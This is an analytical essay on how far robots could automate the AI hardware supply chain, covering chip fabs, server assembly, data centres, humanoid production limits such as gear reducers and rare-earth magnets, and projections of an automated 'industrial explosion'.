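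Unitree's humanoid prices have fallen much faster than its production costs. According to China Daily, its average selling price fell 72%, from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 in the first nine months of 2025, while its average production cost fell only 15%, from 73,200 yuan to 62,200. Most of the price cut therefore came out of Unitree's profit margin, which it can't keep cutting for long. Still, the production cost of about $9,000 shows that a company can build a humanoid cheaply, at least a small one.

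At a price of $30,000, the robot in the example would cost $9.25 an hour if it worked at full human speed. That is slightly more than the $8 for an arm and a tenth of a worker's time, and a longer life or cheaper repairs could eliminate the difference. At half speed, the same work would cost $18.50, which is less than the $30 for a worker but still more than the arm.

Mass production would also make simpler robots cheaper. An arm on wheels can use the same motors, gearing and AI as a humanoid, and it needs fewer motors. Cheaper parts would therefore help robots compete with workers more than they would help humanoids compete with other robots.

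## Which steps in making AI hardware still need people?

Every step still needs people, though some need very few. In the newest chip factories, machines move and process the silicon with hardly anyone in the room, but people install and maintain those machines and work out why chips fail. People also do most of the hands-on work of assembling servers, building data centres and replacing broken parts. Robots are being tested in several of these jobs. Even if the tests succeed, the supply of AI hardware may not grow much faster at first, because the industry is also short of chipmaking machines, electrical equipment and places where residents will accept a data centre.

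### Chip factories with almost nobody inside

Fabs make chips on wafers, silicon discs that are 300 mm across in all leading plants. A wafer of AI chips goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months. Machines lay down a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch part of it away, clean the wafer and measure the result, then repeat much the same sequence for dozens of layers.

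The wafers travel in sealed plastic boxes that hold up to 25 each. Small vehicles carry the boxes along rails on the ceiling, and software assigns each box to its next machine. The vehicle stops above that machine and lowers the box onto a shelf at the front. The machine opens the box, and a small robot arm takes out one wafer at a time.

Fabs automated moving wafers between machines partly because people shed skin and fibres, and one particle can ruin a chip. They could do this because the industry agreed on standard boxes and shelves before it built most of its 300 mm fabs, so one company's vehicles can serve machines from dozens of others.

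Many older fabs have no ceiling rails, so workers carry the wafers. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics plans to use more than 100 humanoids at such sites for routine and physically demanding tasks, according to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*. The company showed a video of one loading a wafer carrier into a machine. Tom's Hardware notes that this automation is far behind that of the leading fabs, which Intel, Samsung and TSMC designed to run with almost no people present. Humanoids would save STMicroelectronics from fitting rails into old buildings, but they wouldn't help make the most advanced AI chips.

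### What the technicians do

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, still employs more than 80,000 people. Many are engineers and managers, but three kinds of work require technicians in or near the fab.

The first is installing chipmaking machines. A large one arrives in many crates. A crew assembles and levels it, connects it to power, vacuum pumps, gases and very pure water, and checks every joint for leaks. Engineers then adjust it until its wafers match those from neighbouring machines, which can take months.

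Chipmaking machines need continual maintenance. In an etching machine, the gas that etches the wafer also erodes the chamber around it. Every so often, a technician opens the chamber, removes the worn parts, wipes away deposits, fits new parts and seals, and closes it again. The machine then has to pump out the air and process test wafers before it can resume production. A badly seated seal can delay the restart by another day.

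According to a white paper on automating this maintenance from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, the industry designed more than 97% of component logistics without robot handling in mind. A robot that could install a new part might therefore be unable to fetch it from storage or unpack it. SEMI wants standards in eight areas, including packaging, machine designs that suit robots, and a common way to connect robots to the machines. The industry would have to standardize the handling of spare parts, as it did for wafer boxes, but spare parts come in far more shapes.

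In late 2024 the chip-equipment maker Lam Research introduced Dextro, a maintenance robot with an arm on a cart that a technician wheels up to an etching machine. It can clean the chamber, fit certain parts and tighten bolts, but only on the machines Lam built it for.

People in the industry expect maintenance to be automated slowly. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* reports a survey of 79 representatives of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average they thought it would take 8.23 years, and about half said ten. The respondents know the machines well, but they may not have allowed for much better AI.

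The third kind of work is fault-finding. If too many chips fail, engineers must find which of hundreds of machines caused it, and the cause may be a valve that sticks only when warm. Software helps by comparing sensor readings across thousands of wafers. TrendForce reports that SK hynix, which makes memory for AI chips, plans to install 2,000 NVIDIA GPUs at its Cheongju site to run AI agents and a digital twin (a simulated copy of the factory). These tools could automate much of the diagnosis, but people would still have to do repairs such as replacing the valve.

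In March 2026, Samsung also presented a plan to have humanoids inspect equipment in its fabs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026). It showed the robots working in a digital twin, or virtual copy, of one of its plants, so this was not yet a factory trial.

### Packaging

In packaging plants, machines do the most precise work, such as placing an AI processor's main chip and memory stacks side by side to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, which no one could do by hand. People bring materials, set up the machines for new products, clear jams and check parts that may be faulty. Plants for cheaper chips have traditionally employed many people for these tasks, often in South-East Asia, where wages are lower.

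In December 2025, STMicroelectronics announced an agreement to use RoBee, a humanoid from the Italian company Oversonic, at its sites around the world (Ngo, 2025, *European chipmaker STMicroelectronics deploys humanoid robots in semiconductor production for first time*). The first one has started work at a packaging and testing plant in Malta, according to IndustryTap's *Humanoid Robots Step Into Chip Factories for the First Time in Europe*. A packaging plant is an easier place to start than a leading fab because it has more carrying work for a robot to take over and looser dust limits.

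### Foxconn's humanoids in Houston

Machines make the circuit boards inside a server. They place thousands of tiny components on each board, solder them in an oven and photograph the result. People then fit the boards into trays, attach cooling plates and hoses, plug in cables, slide the trays into a rack and deal with whatever fails the tests.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that builds many of NVIDIA's servers, wants humanoids to do some of this work. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported in June that Foxconn had been training them to pick and place objects, insert cables and do assembly work. The company aimed to have them in its new Houston plant by the first quarter of 2026, when production of NVIDIA's GB300 servers was due to begin. Foxconn confirmed the plan in October, according to Reuters' *Foxconn to deploy humanoid robots at Houston AI server plant* (2025).

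In March 2026, a senior Foxconn robotics engineer said the company would put "fewer than 10" humanoids on the Houston line in mid-April (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026, *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*). The robots Foxconn demonstrated had wheels and fixed grippers, and they moved parts and fastened screws. The engineer said the company had no timeline for moving them to harder tasks.

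It is unclear whether the robots started on time or how well they have done since. If nine of them worked at 30% to 50% of human pace, as UBTECH's do, they would replace three to five people per shift. Foxconn hopes to build half of the world's AI servers, and customers have booked its production through 2028 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*). It will need many more assembly workers than these robots could replace.

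Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, is a useful source on this question because he is often cautious about robots despite having a reason to promote them. In June 2026 he divided factory uses of robots into three levels, with the assembly of complete systems still awaiting a technical breakthrough, DIGITIMES reported. At Foxconn's technology show that autumn, robots were less prominent than the year before, and the company looked beyond two-legged humanoids to industrial and medical robots (Liao (2026), in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*). Foxconn also has a joint venture with Intrinsic to bring AI-controlled robots to its American factories, using the kind of software that could run on any robot arm (Gordon (2025), in *Intrinsic, an Alphabet company, and Nvidia supplier Foxconn will join forces*).

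Redesigning the servers may save more labour than the humanoids do. NVIDIA said in January 2026 that the trays in its new Vera Rubin racks have no internal cables and are up to 18 times faster to assemble and service than the previous generation. That figure is NVIDIA's own best case, but if it is even roughly right, the redesign removes much of the work that Foxconn was training humanoids to do and makes the rest easier for a robot.

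### Electricians and pipefitters

A large data centre can employ several thousand workers at the peak of construction, and perhaps a few hundred people once it is running. Heavy machines dig the foundations and lift the steel. Electricians then pull cables as thick as a wrist through trays and ducts, bend metal conduit to fit around obstacles, and tighten each connection to a set force, because a loose one can overheat. Pipefitters measure, cut and weld the pipes that carry cooling water, hang them from the ceiling and test them under pressure.

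Electrical work on a construction site is close to the worst case for a robot. The building changes every day, the floor may be covered in rubble or missing, and much of the work is done on a ladder. Electricians rarely bend conduit the same way twice, so a robot couldn't repeat one job thousands of times as it does on an assembly line. The United States has about 800,000 electricians across all types of work, and an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so employers can't train many more quickly.

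Robots on construction sites do the few repetitive jobs. Some print the floor plan onto bare concrete so each trade knows where its equipment goes. Others drill hundreds of holes in a ceiling for pipe hangers, and four-legged robots carry scanners around the site to compare the building with its design. These robots save time on those jobs, but people still do most of the wiring and welding.

Builders can instead move the work into a factory. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced that Foxconn would be the first to build containers in Houston to NVIDIA's design for modular AI data centres, according to 财联社's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026). Foxconn will install and test the equipment before each container leaves the plant, and expects to deliver the first in early 2027. NVIDIA estimates that deployment could take as little as 14 days at a prepared site, EconoTimes' *Foxconn Puts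 Factory Integration at Center of AI Infrastructure Push* (2026) reports.

"Prepared" covers a lot, presumably including foundations, a power connection and a water supply. But the wiring inside a container is done indoors, on a flat floor, to the same plan each time. People will do most of it at first, but a robot would be far more likely to manage the work there than on a building site.

### Power stations and power lines

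A gas-fired power station can run with a few dozen staff, while a nuclear station of similar output employs several hundred. Control systems handle the minute-by-minute running of both. People inspect, repair and refuel, and during a major overhaul hundreds of contractors may arrive to take a turbine apart.

Outside the station, drones photograph power lines, and utilities in China and Japan use remotely controlled arms for some work on live lines. Robots can lift solar panels onto their frames, a heavy and repetitive job on open ground. Crews still put up pylons, join cables and restore power after storms. Storm repairs are particularly hard to automate because the damage is different each time and often blocks the road.

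### Replacing failed parts

When a fault occurs in a data centre, software usually detects it and moves the work to another machine, and a technician replaces the part later. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

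At that rate, a site with a million GPUs would have about 370 hardware faults a day. If each took a technician an hour, the site would need about 46 people a day on eight-hour shifts. That is a small workforce for equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, so the owner would have little reason to buy repair robots just to save on wages. A robot that could replace parts within minutes, even overnight, would be worth more for the repair time it saved than for the wages.

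Robots have changed tapes in storage libraries for decades, because every cartridge is the same shape and slides into a slot. Alibaba has shown a robot that swaps failed disk drives in much the same way. Microsoft researchers have worked on robots that unplug, clean and reseat the small optical modules at the ends of network cables. A GPU is harder to reach, because someone has to disconnect the coolant, pull out a heavy tray and open it. Plugging in even one connector still takes the best robots minutes.

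Another option is to leave broken parts where they are. Microsoft sealed more than 800 servers in a steel tube filled with nitrogen, put it on the seabed off Orkney in 2018 and left it there for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land, perhaps partly because nobody was there to bump them. If hardware faults occurred at Meta's rate and each permanently disabled one GPU, a site would lose about 13% of its GPUs in the first year. An owner might accept that for chips that will be outdated in a few years. But leaving broken pumps, switches and power supplies in place would require built-in spares, since one such failure can stop hundreds of GPUs.

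### Could AI learn what the technicians know?

Even a robot with perfect hands would need to know how to do the work. In his debate with Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee), Timothy B. Lee says thousands of people in Taiwan each look after something very specific, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from causing one particular problem. Little of this knowledge is written down. Lee thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the fabs if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained.

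Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work is profitable. Cotra also argues that AI may become good enough at learning to manage without such training. It would study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The reply about profit is convincing for the fabs themselves. SK hynix's new computers will sit next to the production lines, where they can record which readings came before a fault and what the engineers changed. But chipmakers guard such data closely, from each other and probably from AI companies too. The reply is also less convincing further up the supply chain, where many smaller plants make specialised parts and materials. Coherent's factory in Texas, for example, makes the material for lasers that link NVIDIA's chips. The company expects the factory to create about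 550 manufacturing, engineering and technical jobs, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing jobs* (2026). Each of these smaller plants has its own know-how, and many are less profitable to automate than a leading fab. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these cases, so here she relies mostly on her second reply.

Trial and error in a fab is slow, no matter how clever the learner is. If a wafer takes three months to finish, ten rounds of changes that each depend on the last take two and a half years. Engineers shorten this by testing a few process steps at a time and trying many settings at once, and an AI could do the same. That might reduce decades of trial and error to years, but probably not to weeks.

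TSMC's first fab in Arizona is the closest thing to a real test. In 2023 the company postponed production from 2024 to 2025, saying it could not find enough specialists to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan. Within about two years, the fab was reportedly making working chips at a rate comparable to its Taiwanese plants. As Lee would expect, the missing knowledge caused a delay even though textbooks, money and machines were available. But the delay was short because people who had the knowledge could come and teach it, and in Lee's scenario those people are gone.

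Cotra does not expect people to vanish before AI has worked beside them for years, and Lee accepts that some AI systems might by then hold the information the others need. They disagree about how much AI will have learned by then. Foxconn's experience suggests that the last part of the work is the hardest to automate. Young Liu said in 2025 that the company's simulations of a future factory started from the assumption that AI could replace everyone, but showed that it could handle about 80% of the work and that people did much better on the rest (Asia Electronics Industry's *Foxconn Says Humans Remain Crucial Role in AI Era* (2025)). AI has improved a lot since then, so the figure is probably out of date, but unwritten knowledge is likely to be concentrated in that final 20%.

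### Would more labour mean more AI hardware?

Lee also doubts that human workers hold back chip production. He asks whether a fab would run dramatically faster without them and, if not, why automating it would be so profitable.

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and lasts five years, and its 3,000 staff cost $150,000 each per year. The fab costs $4 billion a year and the staff $450 million, so replacing all the staff with free robots would cut the total by about 10%. If the robots also repaired machines faster, so that the machines were available 90% of the time instead of 85%, the fab would make about 6% more chips. Both gains are worth having, but neither would make the fab dramatically more productive.

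Cotra answers that the world needs more fabs, and that TSMC isn't adding capacity fast enough for the demand she expects. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, adds that attempts to build fabs in America keep running into a shortage of trained people. Labour matters, but so does the supply of machines. A fab needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them, and it ships a few dozen a year. Each has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that take months to polish and measure, and a million robots in Taiwan wouldn't speed up that work.

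Electricity is another limit. Data centres need large transformers to step down the voltage from the grid, and buyers have often waited two years or more for one. Makers of gas turbines also have orders stretching years ahead. Large transformers are usually custom-designed, and workers wind and insulate the copper coils largely by hand, so more skilled labour would help. More factories and more of the special steel for the cores would also help, but manufacturers hesitate to build factories for a boom that might end.

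Extra labour cannot get a data centre built where local people refuse to allow it. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Robots could make local approval harder to win, because construction jobs are one of the main things a developer can offer a town.

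In a separate essay, Cotra argues that once AI is capable enough, rules, culture and physical bottlenecks will not delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She notes that the industry doesn't sell a tightly regulated consumer product, and that AI companies can take over the work of suppliers that move too slowly. Her argument is plausible for a parts factory but less so for planning permission, though a company that loses a vote in one county can try another county or another country.

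At present, labour is the tightest limit mainly where several large projects compete for the same electricians and pipefitters. Elsewhere, a lack of workers often contributes to other shortages, since people also build lithography machines and wind transformers. Using robots at only one step in the supply chain would therefore add little to output. Using them at every step could add a great deal, though production would still be limited by the wait for lithography mirrors and permits.

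| Link | State in late 2026 | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and processing wafers in leading fabs | Automated | Carry, load, process and measure wafers | Supervise and handle exceptions |
| Moving wafers in older fabs | Partly automated | Process wafers | Carry and load them, with humanoids on trial |
| Installing and maintaining fab machines | Mostly manual | Detect many faults, do a few maintenance tasks | Assemble, clean, replace parts, trace difficult faults |
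| Chip packaging | Partly automated | Cut, place, connect and test chips | Supply materials, change set-ups, clear jams |
| Making circuit boards | Automated | Place and solder components, inspect boards | Set up machines, rework faulty boards |
| Assembling servers and racks | Partly automated | Run tests, move some parts, fasten some screws | Fit trays, hoses and cables, fix failures |
| Building data centres | Mostly manual | Dig, lift, mark floors, drill some holes | Wire, weld, hang pipes, test |
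| Running power stations | Largely automated | Control output, monitor equipment | Inspect, refuel, overhaul |
| Building and repairing the grid | Mostly manual | Inspect lines, do some live-line work | Wind transformers, put up lines, repair storm damage |
| Finding faults in data centres | Automated | Detect failures, move work elsewhere | Investigate unusual cases |
| Replacing parts in data centres | Mostly manual | Swap tapes and, in trials, disks and optical modules | Replace GPUs, cables, pumps and power supplies |

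## Could enough robots be built, and how much of that could robots do?

Robots can't take over the wiring, repairs and assembly in the AI supply chain until millions of them have been built. The research group Epoch AI estimates that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Precision gearing would probably run short first. China dominates the supply of finished humanoids and of the magnets in their motors. In the newest robot factories, robots carry parts and machines drive screws, but the gears, chips and magnets are made elsewhere.

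### Growth before and after a surge

In a study for Epoch, Denain and Rivière ask how fast human managers, engineers and workers could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers therefore wanted as many as anyone could build. They mostly leave out help from the new robots because it would matter only once many capable robots were at work.

Production of humanoids doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. If that trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière put little weight on this projection because production is easy to keep doubling when it starts at a few hundred. Growth already seems a little slower, as Counterpoint's forecast of just over 50,000 humanoids for 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months. Production of four-legged robots doubled every ten months, and that trend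 is more reliable because it started from a larger base and buyers already use the robots for real work. Industrial arms, a mature product, took eight years to double.

Denain and Rivière looked at how a sudden surge in demand affected the output of six products. The table shows the factor by which output grew each year before and after the surge.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
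| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | About 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The speed-up range used for robots, 1.4 to 2.2, leaves out the highest and lowest cases. Leaving out rubber is sensible, because American makers started from almost nothing and still needed four years to build an industry. Leaving out drones is harder to justify, because they are the only robots on the list.

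Denain and Rivière assume that humanoid output will reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 and that its doubling time will lengthen to nine months. So far that looks about right. Makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months from there gives about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027. At that pace output grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and a surge would raise the factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years at the surge rates would turn 200,000 a year into 9 to 34 million, close to their range of 10 to 30 million.

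Wartime production may be a poor guide to robot production, and the error could go either way. Governments ordered car makers to build tanks, and nobody is likely to order them to build robots. But a machine that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any product in the table.

### Building the factories

A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or 6 to 9 months at best. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial car production in eight months. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more. Manufacturers can save time by converting a car plant, which Ford did in Louisville in eight to ten months.

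Tesla is both converting its Fremont line and building a robot factory in Texas. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that construction in Texas began at the end of March 2026 and that most of the steel frame was up by September. If production starts there in 2027 as planned, the factory will have taken less time than Epoch's figure of two years.

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of the factory space the world would need on Agility's plant in Oregon, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target. At that rate, building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres), or some twenty plants the size of Tesla's main one in Texas. Tesla is much more optimistic and plans to make 10 million a year in its new Texas robot factory alone. The estimate is also uncertain because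 Agility's plant currently builds only 150 to 500 robots a year.

### Gears run out first

There are enough cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring for a hundred times today's robot production, but not enough reducers, the gearing in each joint.

Epoch's typical humanoid uses three kinds of reducer. *Planetary* reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, go into joints that bear heavy loads, such as those in the thighs. *Cycloidal* reducers, in which an off-centre disc rolls around inside a ring of pins, are common in elbows. *Strain wave* reducers fit into tight spaces such as wrists. In a strain wave reducer, the motor presses a flexible toothed ring against a rigid one with slightly more teeth. If the rings have 200 and 202 teeth, each turn of the motor shifts the flexible ring by two teeth, which makes the joint a hundred times slower than the motor and, ignoring friction, a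 hundred times stronger.

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Each humanoid needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so either supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids. The supply of strain wave reducers would be enough for a million.

These limits assume that robot makers could buy every reducer in the world, so the real limits are lower. Industrial arms use cycloidal reducers in their larger joints. If each of the 570,000 arms built in 2025 used three, they took about 1.7 million of the 2 million cycloidal reducers.

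Dexterous hands could make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand. Others report 25 degrees of freedom, which would fit better with 50 actuators for the pair. Even 50 extra reducers per robot would more than triple the total in Epoch's design, which has about 22. If the need for every type of reducer tripled, the limit would fall to about 170,000 humanoids a year, less than Epoch expects makers to build by the end of 2027 without any surge. Fingers need much smaller reducers than thighs do, so the large types might not run short any sooner, but makers of small ones might not have the capacity. Hands that wear out in weeks would use up more reducers as spares.

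Epoch nevertheless expects the limit to rise quickly. Reducers need accuracy to within micrometres, rather than the nanometres chips need, and their makers don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are investing heavily and accepting low profits. They also work close to the robot makers they supply, so they can improve a design faster than established Japanese firms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge. With a surge, they think output could grow ten to thirty times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They also point out that warehouse work, a likely early market, doesn't require complex hands.

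After reducers, the tightest limits come from torque sensors, which measure the turning force at a joint, and high-resolution encoders, which measure its angle. The current supply of each would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year. The supply of planetary roller screws would be enough for 1.5 million. These screws, which some humanoids use in their legs, turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, with threaded rollers between the shaft and the nut to share the load. The true figures are probably higher, because public data on these parts are scarce.

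### What makers could reach by 2030

| Yearly rate at the end of 2030 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid range is lower than the wartime comparison suggests because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for reducers, which leaves about two years of full-speed production.

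If output grew smoothly to between 5 and 10 million a year, the world would have roughly 5 to 8 million humanoids by then. Billions of people do physical work, so this would hardly affect the economy as a whole. It could matter a great deal for AI hardware, where far fewer people work. TSMC's staff and all the electricians in the United States total about 900,000. A few million humanoids might do much of the work in fabs, server plants and data centres, if they were capable of these jobs and their owners chose to use them there.

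In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee says it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. That is slower than Epoch's plausible path, on which makers could reach 100 million about six years after the surge if output kept doubling every year after 2030. But Lee is counting robots that are cost-effective and easy to repair, and the shortcomings of today's robot hands are a good reason to think those will take longer.

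### Magnets, licences and an American ban

Epoch gives no limit for magnets, the part that has caused robot makers the most political trouble. Most robot motors contain rare-earth magnets, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot. Mark (2026), in *Every humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilos of rare earth magnets*, puts China's share of the supply at more than 90%. At 4.5 kg each, 10 million humanoids would need 45,000 tonnes. The world makes roughly 200,000 to 300,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, so the quantity looks manageable with a few years' notice.

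Getting permission to export them may be harder. China began requiring export licences for some magnets in 2025, and Elon Musk soon told investors that the requirement was affecting Optimus. China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Robotics Industry Raises Supply Chain Concerns* (2026) reports that China has paused its controls until January 2027. The pause probably covers only the broader rules from October 2025, because the licence requirement that affected Tesla stayed in force when China first suspended those rules. Both articles draw on an article promoting an American rare-earth company, which has an interest in making the shortage look serious.

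China also makes most of the finished robots. ChinaTechNews' *FCC Bans Import of Chinese-Made Humanoid Robots, Targeting China's Dominance in Market* (2026) cites analysts who put China's share of the humanoid market at 85%. In a later count, for the first half of 2026, it was 95%.

On 28 July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, added foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The ban applies only to new models that need FCC approval, so Americans can keep the robots they have and buy models already approved (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US Is Banning Foreign Robots*). It also covers robot vacuum cleaners. China threatened to retaliate, possibly using rare earths as leverage (Stan, 2026, *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*). Worldwide shipments of humanoids rose in the following quarter, so the ban has not visibly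 slowed the industry so far.

China announced its own controls on 30 November. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for legged robots that pass any one of several thresholds, such as weighing 80 kg with the battery, reaching 20 km/h or climbing 30 cm. In Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the commerce ministry justifies the controls by saying the robots could be useful for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The ministry says it will approve applications that meet the requirements.

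Two-legged robots are normally exempt from the export controls, so a Chinese company can still sell a humanoid abroad without a licence for the machine itself. But the official announcement also covers software and technology designed for all types of legged robots, including operating systems, data-collection and model-training systems, and dexterous-hand technology. The rules are therefore stricter on software and technology than on finished humanoids, and could make it harder for a Chinese maker to open a factory abroad. Shares in Unitree, which also leads the market for four-legged robots, fell by as much as 9.2%, according to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026).

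These measures push some production out of the country where it could grow fastest. An American company that can't import a new Chinese model has to rely on factories that usually take longer to build, and it may still need Chinese parts. Zhou reports that Tesla has been looking at Chinese suppliers, and that Musk partly blames Optimus's slow start on the many components that nobody sells ready-made.

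### The last 5%

In 1980 a NASA summer study examined whether a factory on the Moon could build copies of itself. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), calls the central problem *closure*, which is whether a system can supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. The system must also supply its own energy and control. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90% to 96% closure was possible for certain products. The rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts", included electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

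A small gap can set the pace for everything else. Suppose each factory has mass *M*, the system makes a share *c* of that mass itself, and outsiders deliver a mass *S* of the missing parts each year. The number of new factories per year can't exceed:

*N* = *S* / ((1 − *c*)*M*)

With 100-tonne factories, 95% closure and 500 tonnes of deliveries a year, the limit is 100 new factories a year. The system can keep doubling while it is small, but deliveries eventually limit how many factories it can add each year. Raising closure to 99% lifts the limit to 500 new factories a year.

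Closure by mass can also overstate how self-sufficient a factory is. If a 70 kg humanoid contains 4.5 kg of magnets, a factory that made everything except the magnets would have about 94% closure but couldn't finish any robots without magnets from elsewhere.

Supplying the last few per cent of a factory's materials can require processing far more raw material. For lunar soil, Freitas and Gilbreath's team calculated that a factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing 2 to 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of product. Getting all of them would take between 45 and nearly 3,000 tonnes, depending on how many rare elements the design used. Ores on Earth are far richer, but a design that avoids scarce materials would still help.

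According to the NASA report, the world's industry already has closure, because its machines and workers together make all its machines. Robots would have to replace the workers. If people still had to do 5% of the work, a fixed number of them could support at most twenty times the output they could manage without robots.

### Robots at work in robot factories

The NASA team proposed reaching a self-copying factory in four stages. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, it would also build other useful products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and would have to make all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts. In the fourth, it would start from ore.

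Today's robot factories have automated pieces of the first stage. UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026 to build more than 10,000 humanoids a year, some legged and some wheeled. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes how it works. UBTECH's own Cruzr robots unload pallets, pick parts, refill bins and carry material between stations, alongside driverless vehicles and forklifts. Automatic stations drive more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners and record how tight each one is. Finished robots then run for over four hours while the plant tests their joints, walking and lifting.

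The plant is meant to finish a robot every ten minutes. At that pace it would need about 1,700 hours to build 10,000, and could build about 50,000 a year running around the clock if it had the parts and the orders. But UBTECH has tested the pace mainly in simulation. The account omits the number of workers and who fits the joints, cables and hands. Fitting these parts is harder to automate than carrying boxes, and at Tesla people still put the screws into each hand.

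The work described so far does not include making gears, magnets or chips. Reducer makers cut gear teeth, harden the steel and grind it to its final shape. Magnet makers grind an alloy to powder, press it in a magnetic field and bake it solid. In both cases, special-purpose machines shape the parts, while people set up the machines, check the parts and repair whatever breaks. Humanoids could take over some of the work people do, but making many more reducers would also require more grinding machines, which themselves contain precision parts.

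Robot labour would also save the least in final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, or at most about 24 hours of work per robot. Replacing those workers would save a maker perhaps a few hundred dollars on a machine that costs tens of thousands. Denain and Rivière expect robots to help more by making parts and building factories faster, but only after the first few waves of capable robots have been built.

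## How fast could output grow if robots built the factories?

If machines did all the work of mining, building and manufacturing, industrial output might double about once a year. Allowing for slow construction and for what people consume, each doubling might take about three years. These estimates all assume that AI and robots can do every job involved, so they are not evidence that full automation is near.

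Writers on the subject call such growth an *industrial explosion*. A company that builds a second factory today has to find workers for it, because it can't manufacture them. Binder thinks this limit is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots did the work, factories could make their own workers, and new factories could be built faster as the number of factories grew.

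### Three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the growth in physical output into three stages. In the first, people wear cameras and microphones while AI tells them how to do each job better and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers who move to manual jobs. Multiplying these factors is generous, because the best firms often own better machines, which advice can't supply, and people who work twice as fast need more materials and equipment.

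In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A large set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together, the factories could reproduce the whole set, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the limit on how fast machines could double. This is by far the most speculative stage, and the growth estimates below are for the second stage.

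### Two routes to a year

One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of an automated economy's first doubling time starts from American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If the manufacturers had made only buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to match what they already had. Labour accounts for roughly half the cost, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running automated factories at night to more than make up for that. They think better management by AI could then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

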